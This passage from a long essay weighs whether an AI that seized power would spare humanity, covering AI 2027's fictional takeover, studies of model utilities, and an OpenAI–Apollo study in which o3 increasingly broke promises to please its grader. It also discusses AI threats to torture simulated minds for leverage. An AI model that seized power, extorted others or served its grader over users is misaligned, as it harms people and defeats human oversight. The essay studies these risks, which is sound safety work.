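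Yet Greenblatt uses similar reasoning himself in his essay for Redwood Research, where he considers whether an AI might pick up a harmful preference about people because they featured heavily in its training. He thinks such a preference is unlikely to last, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the people who happen to be alive. If so, reflection could also remove a wish to protect those people.

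### Three ways to supply approval

Suppose training rewards an AI whenever people approve of its work, and the AI comes to value human approval for its own sake. While it is weak, it can get approval only by doing things people like. After a takeover, it could keep existing people and try to please them, alter their brains so that they approve more often, or breed new creatures to give approval.

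Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the AI sets aside one gigawatt for this preference, about the output of a large power station. Keeping a person alive in a habitat takes 10 kilowatts, and each person sincerely approves of something the AI does ten times a day. An edited person needs the same power but approves 10,000 times a day, or about once every six waking seconds. A small creature designed to approve does so equally often and needs only one kilowatt.

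| Source of approval | Number the AI can keep | Approvals a day from each | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 100,000 | 10 | 1 million |
| Edited people | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| Purpose-built creatures | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 billion |

The creatures provide 10,000 times as much approval as existing people do, so the AI would choose existing people over them only if it valued a creature's approval at less than a ten-thousandth of an existing person's. It would choose existing people over edited people only if it valued an edited person's approval at less than a thousandth of an existing person's.

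An AI might preserve humans if it valued only approval that someone was free to withhold. But then it could breed creatures that were free to disapprove and seldom wanted to. If each of them freely approved 100 times a day, they would still provide 100 million approvals, a hundred times as many as existing people. Adding conditions to the preference changes what substitute the AI would design, but doesn't necessarily lead it to preserve humans. A larger budget would not help either, because the AI would breed more creatures.

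People now alive are safe only if the AI cares about them in particular, as most people care about their friends. Few would replace a friend with someone more agreeable, even if they could. One participant in the debate argues that this way of caring developed over thousands of years because people who received clumsy kindness could object and make others change. On this view, people have far fewer chances to object during an AI's training, so the AI would be more likely to care about humans as people care about animals or cultures, and to feel free to improve them.

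An AI could also have several preferences at once. If it wanted approval and also refused to let existing people die, it could breed creatures that approve of it and house existing people in shelters. Those people would survive because of the second preference, which doesn't conflict with the first.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, ends one of its two storylines with purpose-built creatures. In that storyline, American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to serve their own goals and build a joint successor. The successor gives people cures for most diseases and generous incomes until it is sure of winning. In 2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, it kills them with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival.

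The AI then fills Earth with laboratories and data centres. Human-like creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, sit in something like offices, look at reports of what is happening and approve of everything. This satisfies some of the drives one of the original AIs acquired in training. The story doesn't make this ending more likely, but it shows how an AI could keep the scans for one reason and breed substitutes for another, and neither reason would require it to leave anyone alive.

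In a comment on Redwood Research's site, one of Greenblatt's readers similarly suggests that if an AI took over with some human-related goals, 99% of the time it would run crude simulated humans who praised its work around the clock. The reader admits that the number is made up, and also assumes that the AI would seek as much as possible of whatever it wanted from humans. A rule against harming people would not lead it to do that.

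### What models say about human lives

Researchers have tried to measure what current models prefer, though they can't observe the preferences of a superintelligence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options, since a model might tend to pick whichever came first.

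They then looked for a set of numerical values, or utilities, that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ converts the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If they differ by exactly the amount in the denominator, it is about 84%.

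The fitted utilities matched the preferences of larger models more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues varied how many people from each country an outcome would save, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where U is the model's utility and N is the number of people. They used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If the measurements are right, training left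 the model with a ranking of people that its developers presumably never intended.

That would support Christiano's view that training produces a messy mixture of preferences. But the mixture includes concern for the AI's own wellbeing, the kind of preference Soares expects to distort a weak concern for people. Larger models in the study were also more opposed to changes in their values, though most were less attracted to coercive power.

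The shape of the curve would also matter if an AI acted on it. With a logarithmic curve, saving a million people instead of one gives the AI about 60% of what it would gain by saving eight billion instead of one. It might then be satisfied with a small reserve of humans, even though it preferred saving more lives to saving fewer. The researchers fitted the curve to questionnaire answers, so it is weak evidence about choices involving all of humanity.

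The differences between nationalities may come partly from how the questions were asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in pairs on two scales. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to lean towards one side, but answered "no preference" for every pair when it could choose a neutral midpoint. The study averaged the ratings instead of fitting utilities, but its forced-choice version still reproduced the unequal valuations.

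GPT-4o may value all lives equally, in which case its forced answers only reflect how it breaks ties. Or training may have taught it to give a diplomatic answer whenever one is available. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a ranking that disappears when the model can decline to choose is poor evidence of a goal it would pursue.

### Whether the preferences affect what models do

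In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models to work harder. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus, on questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% average accuracy, so the models' preferences were again consistent.

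The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English, as if entering a competition. Each prompt included a sponsor's promise to pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly, such as saving the lives of people from a country it favoured, and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

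| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role against "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since they improved when the prompt urged them to, but they didn't improve when winning would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. They did write worse entries when winning would pay for something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so training does seem to have produced some aversions that affect behaviour. This slightly supports the idea that an AI might keep a rule against harm even if it had no real wish to benefit anyone.

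The result is less clear about what models want in general, because a model might not believe in the sponsor, or might already be trying as hard as it does for any ordinary request. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) addresses this by studying which real tasks models pick when given a choice. It cites Yamin and colleagues, who found that preferences measured through models' choices were only moderately coherent, and Huang and colleagues, who found that different models state nearly identical values but often act inconsistently with them.

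If a model doesn't act on the values it states, it may be acting on whatever earned it rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tested this on OpenAI's model o3. The researchers took versions of the model from different stages of a training run for capability, with no safety training, to find out whether each version did what its users or developers wanted or what it thought the automated grader would reward.

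These usually coincide, so the researchers had to separate them. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in programming tasks, between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish the work.

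| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader far more consistently. In tests of programming style, where neither choice was better, later versions also moved away from users' preferences and towards the grader's supposed ones. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in an open-weight OpenAI model trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

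An AI that seeks reward wouldn't need even the approving creatures in *AI 2027*. The grader is a program, so after a takeover the AI could run it and give itself perfect marks. If the AI had instead sought high marks only to keep developers from changing its goals, it would have no reason to continue once the developers were powerless. The experiment doesn't distinguish these motives, but the AI wouldn't need people in either case.

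But an AI that sides with the grader in a conflict may still give everyone else some weight. A politician who always puts winning elections ahead of the environment might still sign a conservation law that no voter minded. The experiment shows which preference an AI follows when two conflict. For Christiano's argument, it would be enough if the other preference still had some influence when following it took almost no resources.

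### From present models to a successor

These measurements suggest that developers can't choose an AI's preferences exactly, and that a model's kind words don't prove it would make sacrifices for people. They are weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would spare humanity, because none of the tested models could trade people's lives for galaxies. If asked, a chatbot would very probably say it would give up a billionth of the universe to save everyone on Earth, but its answer might not predict what it would do. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment ranked outcomes consistently but didn't work harder to bring about the ones they preferred.

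A superintelligence would also have options that no current model has. Today, a model that wants approval has to get it from the people who use it, so it will look much like a model that cares about them. The two would act differently only once they could edit people or breed substitutes. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about apparently humane behaviour in general. Good behaviour in training is fairly weak evidence of what an AI will do when it can reshape the world.

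Still, evidence from current models is relevant to Christiano's argument. One commenter thinks the first very capable AIs will probably be language models or other systems that learn from human writing, so debates about all possible minds miss what matters. Such AIs would start out much closer to human concerns than a mind chosen at random. This makes a slight preference for people more likely at the beginning, but the preference would have to last while the AI examined its goals and built successors.

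If each new generation of AIs has a 90% chance of inheriting the preference, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten generations. Another participant expects competition to lower the chance further, since AIs that give any thought to humans might lose ground to AIs that care only about gaining resources. Greenblatt replies that an AI with a small concern for people can pursue power just as effectively as its rivals and act on that concern later, except perhaps in an all-out race.

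## Minds kept but neglected

Most reasons an AI might have for keeping humans require only that they stay available. An AI that hopes to sell human minds to aliens in 500 million years has no use for them in the meantime, and an AI with a rule against killing needs nothing from people. Such an AI would provide only what keeps them available. The harm to them would depend mainly on whether their minds are running.

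### Scans and frozen brains

The AI needs to shield a stored scan from radiation and regularly compare it with other copies to correct errors. A stored scan has no experiences, so a person stored for a million years doesn't notice the time passing.

The number of copies makes a large difference over such periods. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of being destroyed by accident, independently of the others, and the AI replaces lost copies at the end of each century. With two copies of a scan, it would almost certainly lose both within 500 million years. With three, the chance of losing them all is only about 0.5%. A bigger danger is that the AI stops expecting a buyer and deletes every copy at once, or that its successors don't keep the software needed to run the files. The people would then be permanently dead, but they wouldn't have suffered in storage.

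Frozen brains need more attention. According to commenters on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, people now store them in insulated flasks that lose roughly 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day. Someone has to refill the flasks every few days or couple of weeks, and one commenter doubts that anyone would do so during a long blackout, when the living were struggling to survive. An AI could avoid refilling by keeping the brains in permanent shade in the outer solar system, where it is colder than liquid nitrogen. But radiation would slowly damage the tissue, which can't repair itself while frozen, so an AI planning millions of years ahead would do better to scan the brains eventually.

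The post mentions an option that would take even fewer resources. The AI could keep only genetic data and internet archives, then restart humanity later by raising children in a society of AIs that pretend to be human. Everyone now alive would die, and the new children would depend on machines for all their care.

### A closed habitat

Living people need air, water, food, warmth and spare parts. An indifferent AI would have no reason to add privacy, schools, interesting work or treatment for illnesses that don't threaten the whole population.

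The AI might also withhold technology that could threaten it. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers a future where humanity is stuck in the solar system at a low level of technology forever, though he thinks it improbable. Another commenter replies that an AI could easily avoid imposing such limits by giving each person superintelligent guards, which could also help run the habitat, like staff in a retirement home. But an AI that doesn't care how people live might ban the technology instead.

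A habitat with fixed supplies would fail slowly. If it lost a thousandth of its air each year and the AI never replaced any, 37% would be left after 1,000 years. A population growing by 1% a year would double in 70 years and grow a thousandfold in 700, so people would have to limit births or starve. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts a similar shortage in the very distant future, when the universe's resources run down and humanity's small share shrinks with them.

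Turchin quotes a Reddit user's list of ways an AI might treat humans as people treat animals. The item on it closest to this kind of habitat is wildlife, which people mostly leave alone, sometimes help, and sometimes kill when it causes problems.

People might live reasonably well under such neglect. Sotala and Gloor cite research on slum residents, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her surviving son and her marriage. Sotala and Gloor caution that life satisfaction differs from day-to-day feelings, which depend on things like autonomy, respect and having people to count on in an emergency. People in a poor habitat could provide much of this for one another if the AI left them to run it themselves.

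### Emulations left running

A running emulation needs computing power and some input to keep the simulated brain working. A realistic body, a landscape and other people would require more computation. Unless the AI had a reason to provide them, it might leave the emulated person alone in an empty room, or without any senses.

Neglect would eventually kill a person in a habitat, but an emulation can keep running without food or medicine as long as the computer has power. If a software error left the emulation confused or terrified, the AI might never find out, because it would have no reason to check.

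The amount of experience could also become enormous. If about 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, eight billion emulations running at normal speed would take 625 years to accumulate as many years of experience. At a thousand times normal speed, they would take less than eight months. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. If the emulations were miserable, neglect alone could eventually cause suffering on that scale.

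### Why an AI would usually choose storage

If an AI needs people only to remain available, storing scans of their minds is better for it than running them as emulations. Scans use less energy, can't rebel and don't change in storage. The AI could start an emulation from a scan whenever it found a use for one.

Running human minds would take a tiny fraction of the resources an expanding AI could own, so even a slight reason to run them might change its choice. It could have such a reason in three cases.

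A buyer or simulator might reward an AI only for keeping people alive or running. Matolcsi's proposed deal, for example, rewards an AI for running conscious uploads but not for storing scans. An AI that expected a reward for any running human mind could meet the terms with an emulation in an empty room, but one that expected a reward only for people who were free would have to give them somewhere to live and real choices.

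The AI might also have a rule against killing. If it counted scanning that destroys the brain as killing, it would have to keep people alive in their bodies. If it also counted stopping an emulation as killing, it could never switch off a running one, though the rule wouldn't require it to start new ones.

Finally, the AI might want information it could get only by running human minds, such as how a society changes over several centuries. It would still have a reason to stop running them once it had its answer. Experiments could be much worse than neglect for the people in them, but an AI that wanted only occasional answers would save energy by pausing the minds between experiments.

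### Harm from cutting costs

Factory farming shows how an owner can cause suffering without wanting to. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, according to a United Nations estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite. Farmers crowd animals together because it lowers the cost of meat and eggs. Chickens once needed some time outdoors because they ran short of vitamin D without sunlight. Once farmers could add the vitamin to chicken feed, they no longer had that reason to let the birds out. An AI might likewise give people sunlight, company or exercise only until it found an easier way to keep them alive.

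*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* rejects the comparison with farm animals. These animals suffer, it argues, because farmers get something out of them, but a technologically mature AI would need nothing from people, so it would have no reason to put them in bad conditions. It would also know how to build them a good home. Once it had set aside some matter and energy for humans, they could live as well as those resources allowed.

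This is a good reason to expect decent conditions from an AI that cares slightly about people, and the post says its argument depends on such care. One commenter thinks this outcome is fragile, because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out, while one that valued them a little more would share real power with them. The argument is weaker if an indifferent AI keeps people in exchange for payment from a buyer. That AI gets something out of keeping them, and it would benefit from giving them better conditions only if the buyer paid more.

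Ben West is more hopeful about efficiency, in a 2017 argument that Sotala and Gloor summarize. West thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want. If growing meat from cells becomes cheaper than raising animals, people could end factory farming out of the same laziness. Machines have already reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour.

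If an indifferent AI only needs to keep a mind available, West's reasoning supports storage, which is the most efficient way to do so and prevents the mind from suffering. But this reasoning doesn't help when the AI needs the mind to be running. Better technology could then make each emulation more efficient, but couldn't replace it with something that has no experiences. Machines replaced slaves and working animals because they did the work better, and would have done so even if the slaves and animals had felt nothing. If a conscious emulation is the most efficient way to meet a buyer's terms, its suffering doesn't change that. West accepts that efficiency could still lead to suffering, for example in game worlds full of conscious characters.

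The buyer's tastes matter too. A participant in the discussion of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* points out that many people would not want the supposedly efficient alternative because they would find it weird. Diners who insist on meat from real animals keep farms in business. Similarly, an AI could be kept from putting people in storage if an alien buyer insisted on people who had never stopped living.

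People will also often take a little trouble to avoid cruelty, whereas an indifferent AI would take none, so West's argument is more convincing for a future that humans control.

### What isolation does to people

The closest human evidence on minds left alone comes from prisons. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, reviewed 13 studies covering 382,440 prisoners, about 23% of whom had been in solitary confinement, usually in a cell for 22 to 24 hours a day. Every study compared isolated prisoners with those in the general prison population, so the results concern isolation rather than imprisonment.

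Five of the studies, with 4,517 prisoners, had suitable data on psychological symptoms. Prisoners who had been in solitary had symptoms 0.45 standard deviations worse on average. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average prisoner who had been in solitary had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of those who had not. In a study of 229,274 former prisoners, those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year of release, after adjusting for differences such as age, convictions and mental health treatment.

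The evidence is mixed. Three studies found no difference in depression. Another found that prisoners' mental health improved overall during two months of isolation, although it didn't control for other differences between the groups.

Prisons don't choose at random whom to isolate. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of being put in isolation as a punishment. Some of the harm that studies find could therefore have been present before the isolation. But the same review describes a study of 134,188 people in New York City's jails, in which the odds of self-harm were about ten times as high for those who had been in punitive isolation. An odds ratio of 1.23 is far too small to explain that gap by itself, though punished prisoners may also differ from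 others in ways unrelated to diagnosed disorders.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a trial in Romania, avoided this problem by assigning children to care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the project recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months. The researchers drew names from a hat to decide who would move to trained foster families and who would stay in institutional care. They also recruited 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

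*Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the children in foster care did better on cognitive tests at ages four and four and a half, but still scored below those who had never lived in an institution. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a benefit at 16 as well. Nobody ran the institutions to harm children, yet a lack of personal care still did lasting damage. Any plan to restart humanity from stored genomes carries the same serious risk, because an AI could keep the children fed and healthy without giving them the attention they need.

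Confinement seems much less harmful when people have company and a purpose. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) describes six healthy men who spent 520 days in a sealed 550-cubic-metre chamber, simulating a trip to Mars. According to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, all six finished without major health problems, although their blood sugar control worsened somewhat. An earlier 105-day run had no measurable effect on stress or sleep. Six volunteers who knew when their mission would end can't show how millions of people would cope with permanent confinement. Still, their experience suggests that people could tolerate a small habitat far better than one without company or purpose.

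### Whether emulations would react the same way

If an emulation is conscious and reproduces a person's brain accurately, isolation should distress it much as it would have distressed that person. The prison studies may understate the effect. Isolated prisoners still have bodies and meals, they can usually hear other people, and most expect to get out. No prison study covers someone who has no senses or is left alone for centuries.

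An emulation could also spend a very long time alone by accident. If the AI ran it at a thousand times normal speed, asked it one question a day and left it running in between, the emulation would experience about 2.7 years between questions.

An AI could restart the emulation from its original scan each day, which could reduce the harm by keeping the effects of isolation from building up. An imperfect emulation might also lack the hormones involved in stress, which could make it calmer or disturb it in ways no human has experienced. Evidence from humans is therefore a better guide to people in habitats than to emulations, and is least useful for the crudest emulations.

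### Whether a neglected person could die

Some of these people might prefer to die. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated being unable to get out of bed, or relying on a feeding tube to live, as worse than death. Most of the patients were judging conditions they had only imagined, and people sometimes adapt better than they expect. But where the law allows euthanasia, some patients living with such conditions choose to die.

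The AI could make a person's death impossible without ever considering whether they wanted to die. Someone in a habitat could refuse food, and would eventually die of old age unless the AI prevented it. But an emulation doesn't age and probably couldn't shut itself down. Even if it found a way to crash its program, the AI's computers might automatically restart it from a backup, as servers restart failed software today.

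Whether an AI would deliberately prevent a death depends on why it was keeping people:

| Why the AI keeps people | What it loses if someone dies | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for each living person | One person's payment | Prevent the death, or restart the person from a backup |
| Payment for a surviving population | Almost nothing, if enough people remain | Ignore it |
| A rule against killing | Nothing, if the person acts alone | Allow the death but refuse to help |
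| Information from running minds | Possibly the result of a study | Restart the person if it still needs the result |
| Proof for a neighbour that it treats weaker parties well | Possibly the neighbour's trust, if many people want to die | Improve conditions, or hide the deaths |

In several of these cases, the AI would lose nothing by letting people die, but it might never give them an off switch or listen to their requests because it would gain almost nothing by doing so. Sotala and Gloor note that leaving a mind in enormous suffering with no meaningful way to escape could violate a right to autonomy, but an indifferent AI would give that right no weight.

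Pausing an emulation would end its suffering without destroying the person, and would save the AI energy. The AI would keep a suffering emulation running only if it had a reason to run that particular mind. The greatest danger is therefore a deal or rule that requires the AI to run minds regardless of how they feel.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if humans make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have continued. This exception would apply if everyone in a comfortable habitat eventually made that choice. It is less clear whether it would apply if they chose death only because the AI had left them in misery.

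A buyer who cared about the people could insist that they be free to pause or end their own lives, and pay only while they chose to continue. Even an indifferent AI would then have a reason to make their lives worth continuing, because it would lose income if life became so bad that they wanted to stop. The buyer would still need some way to check that the choice was real.

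## Minds kept in order to be used, altered or threatened

A stored mind feels nothing, but storage is no use to an AI that needs something to happen to the mind. An AI might frighten people to study fear, or run carelessly made copies of them because careful ones take more computing power. It might alter people to suit an odd preference, or hurt them to put pressure on someone who cares about them.

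The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental suffering, a side effect of some other aim, from suffering that someone causes deliberately. An indifferent AI could cause either kind. It could deliberately terrify people to collect data, even though it placed no value on their terror.

### Experiments that need distress

An AI preparing to meet other civilizations might want to know how a species behaves when a stronger power arrives, such as whether it would surrender or wreck its own planet first. The AI could test this on simulated humans, but they would have to be afraid. If it removed their fear, it would learn only how calm people respond to an invasion.

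Other experiments would contain suffering without depending on it. The AI might rerun millions of years of hunger, disease and predation to find out how often evolution produces toolmakers. The animals would have to avoid injury for the results to be realistic, but it is unclear whether they would have to feel pain. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to make an animal protect itself, since it is the one that evolved. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that whoever ran such simulations might leave the suffering in for accuracy or to save effort.

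The AI might also rehearse its plans. Saad mentions that an AI confined by its makers could run simulations to test ways of escaping. If it tested threats on emulations of a guard, each emulation might run for only a few minutes, but some would spend that time believing their children were about to die.

The amount of suffering depends mostly on how many people the AI models in detail. Suppose it runs 100,000 simulations of an invasion, and each of the people modeled in detail spends a month in terror. If there are 1,000 of them in each simulation, the total is about 8 million years of terror. With eight billion in each, the total is about 67 trillion years, 13 times as many as all the people in history have lived, and of the two experiments only this one would clearly be an s-risk.

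An AI could have selfish reasons to choose the smaller version, or an even smaller one. After the first 1,000 runs, it might have enough data to build a statistical model of how frightened people behave. Replacing the other 99,000 runs with that model would save computing power and eliminate 99% of the terror. This would work only if frightened people behave predictably enough for a model to learn, and current models predict individuals poorly even in ordinary situations.

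Each experiment would end once the AI had its answer, but new questions could keep arising. Tomasik expects even an AI devoted to making paperclips to reserve at least a few planets' worth of computing power for science and strategy, including planning for a possible alien invasion. An AI that met a new alien civilisation every hundred million years might therefore experiment on its human subjects again many times.

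### Copies with something missing

An AI could also make people suffer by simulating them badly. Tomasik imagines designers who want an AI to create vast numbers of simulated human lives. The AI leaves out some detail so that it can run more lives with the same computing power, and the resulting people develop mental disorders. Others might lose their sanity because their surroundings are so alien. The AI would achieve its goal equally well if none of them suffered.

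Whether the AI would correct the flaw depends on why it wanted the copies. If it used them to predict people, it would notice that panicking copies gave bad forecasts and would have a reason to repair them, but if it only had to keep a certain number of human minds running, it might never check them for flaws.

Rewarding such an AI for keeping its copies healthy can still lead it to run many unhealthy ones. Imagine that a faithful emulation takes ten units of computing power and a rough one takes one unit, but that one in 20 of the rough ones is in constant panic. With 10 billion units, the AI could run 1 billion faithful emulations or 10 billion rough ones, 500 million of them panicking. If a buyer gave it one point for every running mind, the AI would choose the rough ones. It would make the same choice if only healthy minds earned a point, because 9.5 billion of the rough ones are healthy.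 The buyer would also have to deduct more than 17 points for every panicking mind before the AI did better with faithful copies.

The number of suffering minds could be enormous even if failures were rare. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of them suffered, that star would support 10¹⁹ suffering minds, more than a billion for every person alive today.

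Building a good emulation might cause more suffering than running one. In Bradley and Saad's story of the fictional emulation Emma, once she can think clearly, her makers put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals stay the same. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. This stage takes almost two years in the outside world, but Emma lives through about 10 million years. Her makers then test groups of copies for another 10 billion years of experience before they release her for general use.

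Bradley and Saad don't present this as a forecast, and they acknowledge that most real emulations might be deleted before they went through all of it. Emma's makers are humans who want a safe product, but an AI that built emulations for its own use would have similar reasons to test them under stress, and no customers or regulators who might object.

In the story, Emma is most productive at routine office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap and come back from a nice holiday. An AI that wanted useful work from emulations might keep them comfortable just to make them more productive. However, Sotala and Gloor also report Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds might work better. Nobody knows which is true of emulations, and the answer could vary by job.

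### Minds altered to fit a preference

An AI whose training left it with a distorted preference about humans might alter people until they satisfied that preference. If it wanted approval, the altered people might be quite cheerful, but they could still suffer while the AI was changing them. Emma's makers repeatedly induce stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. An AI that understood brains well could presumably make the same change directly, which would be faster. This kind of suffering would come from crude tools and would probably end when the AI had better ones.

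Some preferences, though, could be satisfied only by people who suffer. Developers reward chatbots for comforting users who are upset. If an AI came to value comforting people for its own sake, it would need upset people to comfort, and after a takeover it could create as many as it liked. It would also have a reason to upset them again once it had comforted them. A trait that looks kind in a chatbot could therefore become harmful in an AI that controls the supply of people. This example is hypothetical, and most distorted preferences probably have nothing to do with pain.

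In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi thinks an AI trained on human data could plausibly have strong preferences about what happens to humans, some of which people may find atrocious. He suggests bargaining for a harmless substitute. If an AI loved hunting foxes, for example, a successful civilization could offer it 30 planets instead of 10 if it hunted only robot foxes that feel nothing. He admits that some AIs might accept no compromise that people could tolerate. Robot foxes would not satisfy an AI that wanted its prey to feel real fear, for instance.

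An AI could pursue a preference for much longer than an experiment, because it doesn't run out of reasons to pursue something it values for its own sake. It would stop only if it wanted a limited amount, changed its mind or used up the resources it had set aside. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is 20 galaxies, or about 2 trillion stars. At Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ minds per star, they could support 2 × 10³⁷ minds. The tiny share of resources that might save humanity if the AI's preference were kind could therefore be enough to cause an s-risk if that preference were distorted.

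### Threats to extract concessions

An AI might harm people, or threaten to, in order to pressure someone who cares about them, such as a compassionate alien civilization or another AI with partly human values. If it had kept scans of human minds to sell, it could threaten to run them in misery unless the target gave up some territory. Saad notes that an AI might run such simulations to make its threats believable, or to discipline its own digital workers by moving uncooperative ones into unpleasant simulations.

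A successful threat needn't cause any suffering, since the AI gets what it wanted without running anyone. The danger comes from threats that fail. Suppose an AI demands 10 galaxies, has a chance s of getting them, and loses L galaxies if the target refuses and it carries out the threat. Making the threat is worthwhile if

s × 10 > (1 − s) × L.

If the AI would lose only the tenth of a galaxy's resources needed to run the victims, it needs about a 1% chance of success. If the target would also retaliate by destroying 20 galaxies, the AI needs a 67% chance.

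If a target is certain to refuse, s is zero. Matolcsi thinks Soares may be right that a smart AI would refuse to give in to threats. Refusing is a good defence if others can verify that the target will refuse. It is less reliable when two civilizations meet for the first time, because each might misjudge how firm the other is. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that both sides in such a conflict would prefer to avoid the harm, as in human wars, which rational leaders sometimes fight anyway.

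The AI might also bluff. If the target couldn't see inside the AI's computers, a convincing fake recording of suffering people would work as well as real victims and take fewer resources. A target that could check would protect itself from bluffs, but would also give the AI a reason to use real victims.

If the target's concern grew with the number of people in danger, the AI could create more victims by copying a single scan a trillion times. It might stop when the target gave in, but it would then have evidence that threats worked, and so a reason to make another demand. A target that had always refused would not have given it that evidence.

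Compassion can give others a reason to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor consider giving an AI a simple backup goal in case its makers fail to give it the right main one. They warn against choosing the reduction of suffering, because rival AIs could create a great deal of suffering to force that AI to do what they wanted.

### When the AI's goals are nearly right

Sotala and Gloor list four pathways to mind crime:

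- **Indifference:** the AI gives suffering no weight, and creates conscious simulations whenever they are useful.
- **Extortion:** the AI creates suffering minds to put pressure on an opponent who cares about them.
- **Anthropocentrism:** the AI cares only about humans, or minds sufficiently like theirs, and ignores the suffering of everything else it simulates.
- **Libertarianism about computation:** the AI's makers tell it to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy and let them do whatever they like there, and some of them use it for cruelty.

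Takeover by an indifferent AI is only one of these routes. In the last two, the AI does much of what its makers asked, but nobody told it to protect all the minds it creates.

Tomasik argues that goals close to human values are more likely to produce suffering humans than random goals are. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to fill the universe with anything like a person. But people want a future with people in it, so an AI with nearly human goals might create enormous numbers of them. If its idea of a good life were slightly wrong, which Tomasik calls a near miss, they could all be miserable.

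His essay on the site Reducing Suffering gives two examples. In one, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it fills the universe with minds that have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In the other, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but a sign error makes it pursue the exact opposite. The second outcome would be far worse because the AI would be trying to create the things people most want to avoid.

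Saad describes a small version of the sign error that has already happened. OpenAI accidentally trained its early language model GPT-2 to express negative sentiment, because someone had reversed a sign and the developers were asleep while the training ran. Such errors should be easier to catch in a system that could end the world, since several teams could specify its goal independently and compare the results. Sotala and Gloor discuss Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not direct it to the outcomes people consider worse than death.

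An AI could also learn human values accurately but from the wrong people. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, and they thought preventing the dreams was more important than preventing the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to historical values might make similar choices for everyone.

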